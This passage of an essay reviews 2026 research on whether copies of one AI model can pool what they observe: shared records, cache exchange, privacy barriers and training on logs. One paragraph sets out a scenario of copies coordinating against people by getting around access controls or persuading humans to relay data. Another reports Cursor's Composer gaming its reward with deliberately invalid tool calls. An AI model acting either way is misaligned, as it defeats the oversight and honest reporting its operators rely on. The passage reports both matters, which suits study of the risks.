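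Liu and colleagues conclude that the copies exchange information well but combine it badly. The copies found sensible ways to communicate without instruction. When they needed a maximum, nearly all of them sent their results to one copy, which is the most efficient arrangement. But the most common fault was submitting an answer too early, which left a copy without data it needed. One copy answered after contacting only 28 of the 100 copies. Liu and colleagues class this as a reasoning failure because the copy misjudged whether it had enough information, but it is also a failure to collect the information.

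They also point out that on the easiest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1's partial-credit score (88.0%) was far above its success rate (62.0%), and infer that its copies had nearly all the data. But partial credit measures how close the answers were, and a copy can come close without all the data.

### Choosing what to send and using what arrives

HiddenBench attributes the failure to copies not sharing what they know, while Silo-Bench attributes most of it to what copies do with information after it is shared. Differences between the tasks explain much of this disagreement. Silo-Bench's instructions make clear that the data is divided and that every copy's share counts, so a copy can easily decide what to send. But the calculation is long, and a single error makes the answer wrong. In HiddenBench, a copy cannot tell which of its facts are private, but little reasoning remains once four sentences about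 a bridge and a tunnel have been shared.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, identify three requirements for successful communication. The message format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must select the relevant part, and the receiver must use it correctly. They tested each requirement separately, mainly with two Qwen3.5 models.

One experiment compared sending probabilities with sending the evidence itself. The first copy saw a customer's order, and the second saw the specifications of the delivered product, such as its connector type and capacity. As with the light switches, each copy's estimate of the probability of a match can leave out information the other needs. A program that combined the copies' probabilities in the best available way got 44 of 60 cases right, while a reader that received the specifications themselves got all 60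 right.

In a test of selection, one copy received a repair manual with *K* yes-or-no entries and the other received an error code. If the copy with the manual sends the first message, it needs about *K* bits to be sure of including the right entry. If the other copy asks first, the question takes log₂ *K* bits and the answer takes one. For a manual with 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64. With messages limited to 64 tokens, sending the manual unprompted produced 74 right answers out of 100, while asking first produced 100. Asking first had no advantage when the manual was compressed to fit within the limit.

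The receiver sometimes answered wrongly even when the message was complete. Chu and Shen compressed a manual with 1,024 entries into 256 tokens, and the receiver found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. When it was allowed eight times as much reasoning, it found all 25. A small Gemma model failed at the earlier step of sending the message, leaving out the error code in 32 of the 50 exchanges where its job was to send it.

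A chain that wants to pool observations would need different fixes for these problems. Requiring copies to disclose their evidence would help in the evacuation, but it wouldn't stop a copy from adding up a hundred numbers wrongly. The chain would do better to have an ordinary program add the numbers.

### Finding the facts in documents

HiddenBench gives each copy a private fact already written out as a sentence. At work, a copy is more likely to have a long file in which one line matters. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this makes the task. They took problems from 12 collections of documents, including contracts, tax law, company filings, medical papers and software code. For each problem, they looked for the smallest set of passages that together supported the right decision. If any one of these passages was missing, the decision was no longer certain.

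They then compared three arrangements. In the easiest, one copy received all the key passages. In the next, each passage went to a different copy, and a coordinator questioned the copies one at a time before deciding. In the hardest, the copies received the original documents and had to find the passages themselves. The eight models tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and two sizes of Qwen3. Dividing the passages lowered the average success rate across the models by 22.9 percentage points, and making the copies find the passages lowered it by a further 19.9.

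The second loss arises even though the information is already in some copy's context. Avoiding it is closer to what the man on the spot does when he picks out the one circumstance that matters. Documents are still an easier case than a shop or a loan meeting, because everything relevant is already written down, including the clause that the copy overlooks. In a shop, nobody may have written down that the freezer door sticks. These experiments leave out the noticing and recording that a real observation needs.

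Park and colleagues also traced some losses to particular steps. On 59 financial problems, nearly every copy with a key passage got to speak, but when one copy had several passages, the coordinator's questions were often too narrow to elicit them all. Letting the copies speak in turn, without questions, did better by 17.8 points when each had one passage and by 31.4 points when one copy had most of them. A coordinator that does not know what a copy has seen may ask a narrow question, and the copy may answer only that question and leave out other relevant passages.

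Asking every copy to contribute can make the group less accurate. In 44 tax problems, some copies had no key passage. When those copies received background documents, the group's success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%, although the copies with key passages had the same information as before. The researchers then removed the messages from copies without key passages and left the other messages unchanged. The success rate rose from 21.2% to 68.9%. The decision-maker had the necessary facts in both cases, but the extra messages led it to wrong answers, whether because of their length or their content.

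This limits the use of forced disclosure. It worked in HiddenBench because each copy had only a few short facts. If a thousand shops each sent every document they had, the decision-maker would have to search all of them for the relevant ones. Very short messages also lower success. For GPT-5.5 on two legal collections, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased success from 55.3% to 78.6%, and a limit of 256 tokens brought no further gain.

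### Steering the discussion

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a program to decide which copy should speak and what to ask it during discussions on HiddenBench. After each message, the program collects every copy's probabilities for the options and measures how uncertain the group is, how much the copies disagree, and whether the message added anything new. It can then ask a copy to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, supply a new fact, or share its evidence if it has said little. Requests about disagreement go to the copy whose probabilities differ most from the average, and requests for evidence go to the copy that has spoken least. The program supplies no evidence and does not vote.

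With the simplest controller, which follows fixed rules, groups averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when the copies spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek-v4-Pro rose from 43% to 100%. On 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the controller matched or beat a single round of votes by copies that had all the facts but did not discuss them. Babu and colleagues suggest that facts may be easier to combine when they arrive in stages with explicit disagreements than when they arrive all at once. Performance fell most when the controller no longer asked quiet copies to contribute, which fits the evidence that the main problem on these tasks is copies not sharing their private facts.

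The controllers' scores are fractions of 45 tasks, whereas the scores for ordinary discussion and full information appear to be averages over all 65, so some of the difference may come from the choice of tasks. The controller also uses a lot of computation. To check a proposed request, it has copies generate the replies to every possible request, compares the results and keeps only one.

Baselines on HiddenBench also vary greatly with the test settings. In the Consilience comparison, copies of Qwen3-8B that spoke in a fixed order were right 14.9% of the time. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured 64.2% for the same model, before any special training, in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. They let each copy reason at length before its final vote, which may explain part of the difference. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on all 65 tasks in Li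 and colleagues' main test, but only 17.3% in ordinary discussion on the 18 tasks they used to test forced disclosure. Because some of these baselines were unusually low, an operator may not get the large improvements in these papers from every method.

### Training copies to share

Developers mostly train models to work alone, so poor sharing may reflect a lack of practice. Chen and colleagues tested this with a game about ratings. A table rates four options as poor, average or good on each of five attributes, and the option with the highest total is the right choice. Each copy sees part of the table. For every copy *i*, a program calculates *p*ᵢ, the probability that the right option deserves given what that copy has seen and heard. The team's total surprise is

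Φ = −Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A message earns a reward for how much it lowers Φ. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, each listener's surprise falls from 2 bits to 1, so the message is worth 2 bits before some adjustments. Repeating a rating that everyone already has earns nothing. A question earns a reward based on what a truthful answer would be worth, and inventing a rating is penalized. Copies also earn rewards for using what they have heard to choose an option and add up the totals.

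After about 15 hours of training on this game, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on HiddenBench rose from 64.2% to 75.0%, and its success rate on Silo-Bench rose from 63.5% to 68.9%. Each of the three small models the researchers trained improved on all seven collaboration tests held out of training. Rewarding only the team's final choice in the same game raised Qwen3-8B's HiddenBench accuracy to just 67.3%. Crediting each message appears to train the model better, since a right answer doesn't show which message made the difference.

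In one pair of conversations, held before and after training, four copies had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. The facts given to all four favoured Central Depot, which was near a highway and had modern loading equipment. Only one copy knew that Central Depot's generator was destroyed, and only one other knew that Hilltop Storage was the only site with a full staff. Before training, neither copy stated its fact, and all four chose a third warehouse that had lost half its roof. After training, both copies stated their facts in the first round, and all four chose Hilltop.

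In a counting task from Silo-Bench, four copies each had a list of words and had to find how many times "delta" appeared across all the lists. The untrained copies exchanged only their counts, one of which was wrong, and agreed on a total of 18 when the right answer was 5. After training, one copy still miscounted its own list, but it sent the words along with the count, and another copy checked them and corrected the total. A Hayekian might appreciate this change, because a head office that receives only counts cannot see what went into them.

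The improvement was incomplete. Across the three models, an automated judge found that copies ignored one another's contributions in 22.8% of conversations after training, down from 26.3%, and withheld information in 18.7%, almost unchanged from 18.5%. In HiddenBench, Qwen3-8B's copies stated 74.3% of their private facts after training, up from 68.5%.

Park and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded only the quality of the final decision. When they trained the coordinator and the other copies together on contracts, the share of problems in which the coordinator questioned every copy rose from 80.6% to 100%, although it was not directly rewarded for this. The score on contracts rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. The coordinator also questioned every copy on merger agreements, which were not in the training, but the score there barely moved, from 5.1% to 5.6%. The habit of asking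 transferred to unfamiliar documents more easily than the ability to find the right clause in them.

Training without a coordinator did better. On financial problems for teams of four, a larger team size than any in that document collection's training set, the score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, and the share of discussions in which every copy spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%. In a further test, giving the same decision-maker the trained conversations instead of the untrained ones raised the score by about 7 points, while replacing the decision-maker made no clear difference. Each of these experiments was a single training run.

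These small models improved even with little training. Large losses from dividing facts among copies therefore depend on how particular copies behave under particular arrangements, and are not evidence of a fixed limit on what identical copies can pool.

### Newer models

Few of the hidden-profile results cover the strongest models of late 2026. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests several of them on a wider range of teamwork, including sharing, handling conflict and taking over work. Among 18 models, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 76.6, and reached 82.2 with more reasoning effort. The test also included leading models from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5) and OpenAI (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra). The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 59.9. These scores combine many skills and cannot be compared with the percentages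 from HiddenBench.

Better reasoning will not necessarily solve the problem. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning made copies more likely to adopt a majority's answer, and in HiddenBench a strong score with full information did not predict a strong score in discussion. The 30.1% average is also a poor guide to future performance, because DeepSeek-v4-Pro needed no further ability once a simple set of rules decided who spoke next.

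### Right answers with facts missing

Most of these tests score only the final choice, but a group can choose correctly after losing much of what its members knew. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical records and disaster reports among copies and scored both whether the group answered a question correctly and how well it could reconstruct the full set of facts. In two comparisons where all the information was reliable, dividing it lowered the answer score by 6.9% and 12.4%, and the reconstruction score by 34.2% and 34.3%.

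The gap exists because answering one question requires only some of the facts. If the grocery chain asks tonight which shops should order frozen food, the copies can answer correctly while losing a report that the loading door at Station Street has jammed. Nobody will notice the loss until someone schedules a delivery there.

False reports can survive in the same way. When one copy had misleading evidence and the shared background also contained errors, groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly on average but scored only 43.1% on reconstruction. When Wan and colleagues had a model write broader treatment plans from medical summaries that still contained errors, 43% of the plans conflicted with plans based on the true records. Comparing conflicting reports and checking each shared fact before keeping it raised the reconstruction score by 83% on average, and the score for right answers by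 18%.

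## Shared records, exchanged internal states and permission to pool

A shared record can keep a fact that nobody needs yet, such as the jammed loading door at Station Street. The copy there records it in a database, and next week a copy planning a delivery can look it up, even if the first copy has stopped running. The two copies never have a conversation, and their weights stay the same.

### Writing, indexing, retrieving and reading

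A search can find information about the door only if the Station Street copy has recorded it. If its instructions mention only frozen food, it may not record the door, or it may write "delivery late" and omit the cause.

Software then has to index the entry so that other copies can find it. Many systems turn each entry into an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. When a copy searches, the software embeds the query too, and compares its list *q* with the list *e* for each entry:

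similarity = (*q* · *e*) / (|*q*| |*e*|)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. The software puts the few highest-scoring entries into the copy's context.

A search for "delivery problems at Station Street" would probably return the entry about the door. But a copy choosing a lorry may have no reason to suspect a problem. If it searches for lorries free on Tuesday, it will get entries about lorries, because the search measures resemblance to the query, not relevance to the decision. A driver at the shop can see the door without having to think of the right query.

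An entry can also be out of date by the time a copy retrieves it. If an engineer repairs the door on Friday and nobody updates the record, a copy that reads it on Monday will send the delivery elsewhere unnecessarily. A date on the entry shows how old it is, but not whether the door still sticks.

Finally, the copy has to use what it retrieves, and the entry may be one line among thousands in its context.

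### A common hub for copies working on one question

*AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared record that deals with some of these problems. Several copies of a model research the same question on the web at the same time. When a copy's context reaches 64,000 tokens, a smaller model condenses that stretch of work into a note on what the copy established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the original text in the copy's context to free space, and the shared record stores both.

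Other copies can see the notes. If a note looks useful, a copy names the stretch of work it wants and what it hopes to learn. The hub's model then rereads the original text and writes an answer. The notes give a copy some idea of what the record contains, so it relies less on guessing the right query. Hu and colleagues trained the hub's model partly by rewarding notes and answers that helped the whole team succeed, and left the copies unchanged.

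They tested the hub on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long chains of web searches. One copy of DeepSeek-v4-Flash was right 56.2% of the time, and two copies with a hub were right 71.2% of the time. When a coordinator instead divided the work between two copies and combined it, they were right 59.0% of the time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 36.0% with one copy, 50.0% with two copies and a hub, and 44.5% with two copies and a coordinator.

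Part of the gain over a single copy comes from having two attempts, because the team gave the more confident copy's answer. Each copy with a hub could also take up to 150 steps, compared with 100 under a coordinator. The average accuracy of the individual copies is a better measure of sharing, because extra attempts alone would not raise it. In a further test with one to eight Qwen copies, this average rose sharply with the first few added copies and levelled off at about five. Each copy also did fewer web searches as the team grew, which suggests that it was reusing the others' work.

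The researchers think the average levelled off because each copy had taken in about as much from the hub as it could hold. Another possible reason is that identical copies tend to search in similar places. Teams of different models consulted the hub several times as often as teams of identical copies of about the same size, and Hu and colleagues suggest this was because a different model's notes were more often new. A record in ordinary language doesn't depend on shared weights. The levelling-off need not apply to the grocery chain, because copies in a thousand shops each observe a different place, whereas these copies were all searching the same web for the same answer.

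### Notes that helped and notes that misled

One BrowseComp question asked when a certain nineteenth-century store in Shanghai was founded. A copy asked the hub for a teammate's work and received a list of six shops, with the reasons for rejecting or doubting each one. The teammate had not found the store but thought it had sold foreign cloth. The copy followed this suggestion and found Dafeng, founded in 1853, which was the right answer. Using the hub, it avoided repeating several failed searches, which people often don't bother to write down. The other two copies in the team had access to the same hub but answered 1885 and 1848.

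In another case, three copies looked for a building that met eight conditions. The correct answer was Fort Henry. The copies noted that a prison farm in Sugar Land, Texas, was the only place they had found that met one unusual condition, about the father of someone who had helped preserve the building. They also noted that Sugar Land had about 87,000 people when the question required at least 100,000, and that the farm probably did not fit. One copy retrieved all these notes and still answered with the prison farm, with a stated confidence of 65%.

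Here writing, indexing and retrieval had all worked, but the copy then gave one striking match more weight than several clear failures. Hu and colleagues suggest storing each candidate's status in a fixed field, such as "ruled out", and having the system block any answer with a recorded failure. The grocery chain could do the same by refusing to book a delivery to a shop whose door has the status "jammed". This works for problems that the designers of the fields anticipated.

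### Room in the context

An operator could try to avoid the search by giving every copy the whole record. Each copy in the AgentFugue tests had a context of 128,000 tokens, which holds roughly 100,000 English words. Some models accept far more, such as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take a million tokens in 2024. But if each of a thousand shops wrote 150 tokens an hour, the record would fill the smaller context in less than an hour and the larger one in less than seven.

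Text that fits into the context may still make the copy less accurate. Hu and colleagues varied the hub's context budget while two Qwen copies worked on BrowseComp. Accuracy rose from 47.5% with a budget of 16,000 tokens to 58.0% with 32,000, then fell to 50.0% at 64,000, 47.5% at 96,000 and 36.0% at 128,000. A single copy without a hub had also scored 36.0%.

Their explanation is that a small budget cuts off useful evidence, while a large one fills up with stale or unhelpful material. The budget also appears to set how long a copy works before it writes a note, so with a large budget its teammates would receive its notes later and less often. The experiment does not separate these effects. Either way, a longer context did not remove the need to select material, which fits Park and colleagues' results on tax problems.

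### Passing on the computation

A written entry contains only what its writer could put into words, which may not include the dock instance's reasons for doubting the captain's figure. Copies of the same model can also pass on the internal states they computed while reading the captain's messages.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key *k* and a value *v*. To produce the next token, it computes a third list, the query *q*, and compares it with the key of each earlier token *j*:

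*α*ⱼ = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q* · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries in a key. The layer then adds up the values, weighting each by *α*ⱼ, so a token whose key matches the query has more influence on the result. A real layer does this several times in parallel. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, the program stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

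The operator can copy the dock instance's cache into the instance that has cargo to place. The second instance can then continue almost as if it had read the captain's messages itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes doing this by joining the two caches at every layer and renumbering the token positions. The method assumes that both instances have the same weights and encode position the same way.

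Copies with identical weights can read each other's cache directly because the receiver's queries and the sender's keys come from the same learned calculation. In a separately trained model, the same numbers would mean something else, even in lists of the same length. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had to train a translator for each pair of different models, but needed none for copies of one model. Identical copies have a clear advantage in this kind of exchange over two people or two unrelated models.

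Shared weights also limit what a cache can add. The dock instance computed its cache from its weights and its context. The other instance has the same weights, so if it received the whole context as text, it would compute the same cache, apart from rounding. A cache can therefore convey more than a summary, but no more than the full text.

The full text is also much smaller than the cache. In Qwen3-4B, each token adds 73,728 numbers to the cache, which take about 1.2 million bits at the usual precision. Naming the token takes about 17 bits, roughly 70,000 times fewer. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that choosing a single token discards the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was. That is true of a short message, but a receiver with the same weights and the full context can recompute this information, so the cache mainly saves computation.

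### Comparisons with text

In the *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) experiments, passing caches between different models was on average 2.5 times faster than exchanging text and about 3% to 5% more accurate. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) sent a compressed form of the information that the receiver lacked. When sender and receiver had different contexts, this was 8.5 times faster than sending text and produced 23% more answers that were exactly right.

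The results are less favourable for copies of one model. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), four copies worked on each problem in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy passed the next either text, the cache from every layer, or the cache from one layer that had proved especially useful to the receiver. The table gives accuracy and average time per problem for Qwen3-8B.

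| Test | Text | Cache from all layers | Cache from one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 95.1%, 27 s | 93.7%, 7 s | 94.2%, 7 s |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 89.6%, 111 s | 80.5%, 63 s | 88.4%, 57 s |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.0%, 246 s | 46.4%, 88 s | 49.4%, 115 s |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 60.0%, 594 s | 36.6%, 513 s | 53.3%, 758 s |

Text was slower in most cases but always more accurate. It also let the copies reason more. On the graduate-level questions, the copies that used text wrote about 7,300 tokens per problem, while those that passed on the full cache wrote about 2,500 and did only a limited number of reasoning steps without words. The extra reasoning in text, rather than the channel, probably explains some of the difference in accuracy.

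The full cache for one graduate-level question contained 262 million numbers, or about 525 megabytes, and the single layer took up about 14 megabytes. The text would take about 13 kilobytes if sent as token IDs. The single layer looks smaller than the text in Zhang and colleagues' comparison because they count text as embeddings, with thousands of numbers for each token.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

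A rise in accuracy does not prove that information got through. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing each cache with one that the sender had computed for a different problem. On competition mathematics, the right cache raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B copies by 15.0 points and the wrong one raised it by 8.3, so only 6.7 points of the gain depended on the cache's content. For Qwen3-8B, the right cache raised accuracy by 10.0 points, 1.9 more than the wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. The tests used 60 and 40 problems respectively.

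*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in Cache-to-Cache. Cache-to-Cache raised accuracy on school science questions by 15.4 points, but the gain was only 0.4 points smaller when the messages came from unrelated questions. The trained connection between the models improved the receiver almost regardless of what the sender transmitted.

Wu and colleagues then trained a connection that did depend on the message. The sender drafts an answer and passes on the draft's keys and values. On a test of general knowledge, a small Qwen model scored 37.5% alone, 78.0% with messages from a much larger model, and 36.4% with messages meant for other questions. A receiver can therefore make good use of another model's internal states, but in this test both models saw the question, and the larger one contributed ability rather than a private fact.

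Sharing private facts seems to require much more of the cache. Chen and colleagues had one copy of Qwen3-4B pass its cache to another, with parts of the cache set to zero. When the receiver could also see the question, keeping 10 of the cache's 288 parts gave 88.3% accuracy on simple mathematics, compared with 91.7% for the whole cache. When only the sender had seen the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts and recovered only when more parts were kept. The single layer in the previous comparison may have been enough because all four copies could see the question.

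### Internal states and private facts

The closest test of the pooling claim is in *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026). It adapted the 65 HiddenBench tasks and divided the facts among copies of Qwen3-4B, which reported to a coordinator. The team's answer was exactly right in 22 tasks (33.8%) when the copies passed on full caches and in 15 (23.1%) when they used text. With so few tasks, the difference could be partly luck, although a score that gave credit for partly correct wording provided stronger support for the cache. In 10 of the 21 correct cases examined, removing a copy with essential facts changed the answer, so at least some of its facts were reaching the coordinator.

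The caches took up about 279 megabytes per task, for facts that would fit on a page or two. The coordinator was still wrong about two thirds of the time. It was a small model, but it received everything the other copies had computed and often failed to combine that information correctly.

Chen and colleagues got a stronger result with three agents. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model each read a document without knowing the question. A smaller model later received a question that required both documents. The smaller model gave exactly the right answer 56.0% of the time when it used the translated caches, 23.8% when it received the documents as text from the two copies, and 35.9% when it had all the documents from the start.

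The caches did better than the documents themselves, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage of the channel, because the researchers had trained the translator on this type of task and had not given the smaller model similar training for reading the text. The arrangement is still useful. A copy at the dock can process the captain's messages today, and another copy can use the result tomorrow to answer a question that nobody had anticipated.

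### Miscommunication after the words are gone

Dwarkesh Patel expects exchanges of this kind to end almost all miscommunication inside an AI firm. They do remove one important cause, because the sender no longer has to choose which facts and impressions to put into words. The dock instance's doubts about the captain can reach the other copy without anyone stating the reasons for them. For identical copies, this answers much of Polanyi's objection.

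But a cache, like the recording of the loan meeting, can't contain information that the sender did not observe. If the dock instance never asked the captain about a second booking, its cache won't contain the answer.

Caches also take up room in the receiver's context. If a thousand shops each sent a cache covering 100,000 tokens, the receiver would have to work with keys and values for 100 million tokens. Even for a model as small as Qwen3-4B, these would need almost 15 terabytes of memory. Someone would still have to decide which shops' caches to load, which raises the same problem as searching a written record.

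Patel mentions in a footnote that AI firms may want to keep communicating in separate tokens, because compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this idea, since one layer of the cache was more useful than all the layers together. Text also helps any firm that still answers to people because, as Liu points out, people can read it to check what the agents are doing, whereas they need special tools to interpret a cache.

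### Permission to pool

In the examples so far, the copies have all worked for a single chain, bank or firm. In practice, instances of the same model serve rival companies and private individuals. Suppose the owner who wants more time to repay a loan also has a loan from a second bank. An instance at the first bank has learned that his supplier stopped giving him credit, and an instance at the second bank is about to lend him more. The two instances have the same weights and may run in the same data centre. Sending the fact between them would take less than a second, but the first bank owes its client confidentiality and does not want to help a competitor.

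The companies that run the models promise to respect such boundaries, though the promises differ for businesses and consumers. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on data businesses send through its API unless they opt in, and it normally deletes that data after 30 days. Google's cloud terms also rule out training on a customer's data without permission. Consumers who use ChatGPT must opt out to keep OpenAI from training on their chats.

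Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on the chats of consumers who allowed it. It may keep those chats for up to five years, compared with 30 days for users who decline. The change did not apply to its business customers. Permission to train on chats lets a provider use them to change the weights, but it does not give one customer's instance the right to look up what another customer wrote.

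Personal agents similarly keep users' memories separate. The software saves notes under a user's account and loads them only into that user's contexts, so millions of users can share one set of weights while each has a private record. When Anthropic introduced memory for Claude's business users in September 2025, it also separated memories by project, so that details of one client's work would not appear in another's.

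This barrier is mostly legal and contractual. A provider that stores both banks' conversations could build a single index over them with ordinary software. It refrains because of its contracts, its reputation and the law. EU data protection rules, for example, restrict how companies can reuse personal data for purposes incompatible with the original one. With the consent of everyone concerned, the provider could remove the barrier quickly.

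Some customers add technical barriers. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so the developer never receives the conversation. It can also encrypt its records with a key that only it holds, or arrange for the provider to delete each conversation immediately. In these cases, changing the terms would not be enough to pool the data, because the provider would have nothing it could read.

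The difference matters for Karnofsky's scenario, in which copies in companies all over the economy wait for a chance to act together against people. These copies would ignore a confidentiality clause, but they would still need a way to reach one another. If an instance can read only its own customer's files and send messages only to approved addresses, it would have to get around those controls, or persuade a person to pass the information on, before it could pool what it has seen.

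## Training the model on what its instances observe

A provider with permission to use its customers' conversations can also train on them. Only training puts new facts into the weights. When it succeeds, every copy running from the new weights has those facts without having to search a record or read a message. A copy planning deliveries would have the fact that the door at Station Street is jammed in its weights, along with the rules of freight.

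### From a log to a new version

Suppose the grocery chain lets a developer train its model on the shops' records. Software at each shop logs what the instance had in its context, what it did and what happened next. Another program removes duplicates, private details and logs with nothing to learn from. The developer turns the rest into training signals. In supervised training, the signal is text the model should have produced, and training makes each of its tokens more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the signal is a reward for something the model did, and training makes well-rewarded actions more probable. Either signal changes each weight slightly. The developer tests the new weights and, if they pass, sends them to every server that runs the model.

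Cursor, which makes a code editor, goes through this cycle unusually fast. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their responses into rewards, uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, and tests that the model has not become worse. This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In a comparison with the earlier version, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

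The speed matters because a reward is evidence about the version that earned it. Once the weights change, the old rewards are less reliable. For Tab, a Cursor model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types, releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

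0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best to show only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The choice of logs also affects what the model learns. Cursor at first discarded any log in which Composer sent an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to send an invalid request whenever it was likely to fail at a task, because it received no negative reward for a discarded log. Cursor now keeps those logs and penalizes the model for them.

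Carmakers use the same cycle with vehicles instead of programmers. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, said that customers' cars uploaded a clip whenever they detected one of 221 kinds of event, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. Tesla labelled the clips, retrained its network centrally and sent the new version back to the cars to find more failures. Seven rounds produced about a million ten-second clips, totalling 1.5 petabytes. From these the network learned skills that work on any road, such as judging the speed of a braking car. A car that came to a flooded underpass would have uploaded a clip of it only if it detected one of the 221 kinds of event there.

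### How often the leading models change

Most providers update their models much less often than Cursor. Jackson and colleagues write that others train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release a new model every few months. In July 2026 Thinking Machines wrote that developers train most AI in a handful of places and then freeze it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) still describes models as "trained once and frozen". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release their leading models as separate numbered versions, and none of them appears to have announced a general model whose weights change continuously with use. Composer is a specialised coding model, and even its weights change in steps.

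Researchers have gone further in experiments. The November paper describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own weights and raised its score by 6.6 points. Doing this in a product is harder to justify. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, outside approvals and reports from people who tried to make it misbehave. All of these apply to one exact set of weights, so an operator who changes the weights can no longer rely on them. The same paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. Without such a method, a bank that has spent months getting a model approved has a good reason to keep it frozen and put new facts in a database.

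### What a reward leaves out

Cursor's rewards can teach Composer what programmers tend to like, but they are much less suited to teaching it a fact about one customer's code. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by planting secret numbers in training records. Each secret appeared only in the answer, so the model could not work it out from the question. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones, while reinforcement learning stored none.

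The difference arises because supervised training shows the model the answer, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try answers and rewards the good ones. A model that never produces the secret never gets the reward for it. A right-or-wrong reward also carries at most about one bit of information per attempt, while a two-digit number takes 6.6 bits to specify. Rewards could teach a model which of two suppliers the Mill Road manager prefers, since it would soon try both, but they would not teach it the compressor's serial number, which it would be very unlikely to guess.

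Composer's five-hour cycle therefore probably spreads good habits more than local facts. To get the fact that the Station Street door is jammed into the weights, a developer has to train the model on text that states it.

### Learning a fact from training or from context

Such text may still produce knowledge that a copy can't use. Suppose the chain trains its model on the sentence "The freezer at Mill Road is a Polar 400", and the manufacturer then recalls the Polar 400. Somebody has to ask which shops have one, and a copy may be unable to answer because the question reverses the order of the sentence.

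Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested reversals of this kind on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of an invented film. For some, the name always came before the description. The model was given a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. With the whole dataset in its context, it was nearly always right. After ordinary training on the same sentences, it was almost always wrong, worse than guessing. It tended to choose names that had come after a description in its training text, whether or not they fitted.

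The model also combined statements much better when they were in its context than when it had only been trained on them, though training helped somewhat. For example, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, it should conclude that all troff are yomp. With a larger dataset of mutually supporting facts about invented animals, the model could reverse some statements after training alone, and the advantage of context was smaller.

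Lampinen and colleagues remedied this by having the model reason about the documents before training. With the documents in its context, the model rewrites each sentence, reverses it and works out what follows from it together with the other documents. The developer then trains the model on all of this text. On several tests, the trained model did at least as well as a model with the facts in context. But the developer has to generate these inferences in advance, without knowing which of them anyone will need. This is clearly worthwhile for a tax rule that thousands of copies will use for years, but hard to justify for a door that an engineer will fix on Friday, especially when the alternative is to put one line in the context of the copy planning the delivery.

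### Forgetting the earlier facts

A chain that trained its model every night would also be changing weights it had already changed the night before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured how this affects facts the model learned earlier. They taught a small model, Qwen3-4B, twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They then asked about the first nineteen. Some questions only required the model to repeat a fact, while others required it to use the fact, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

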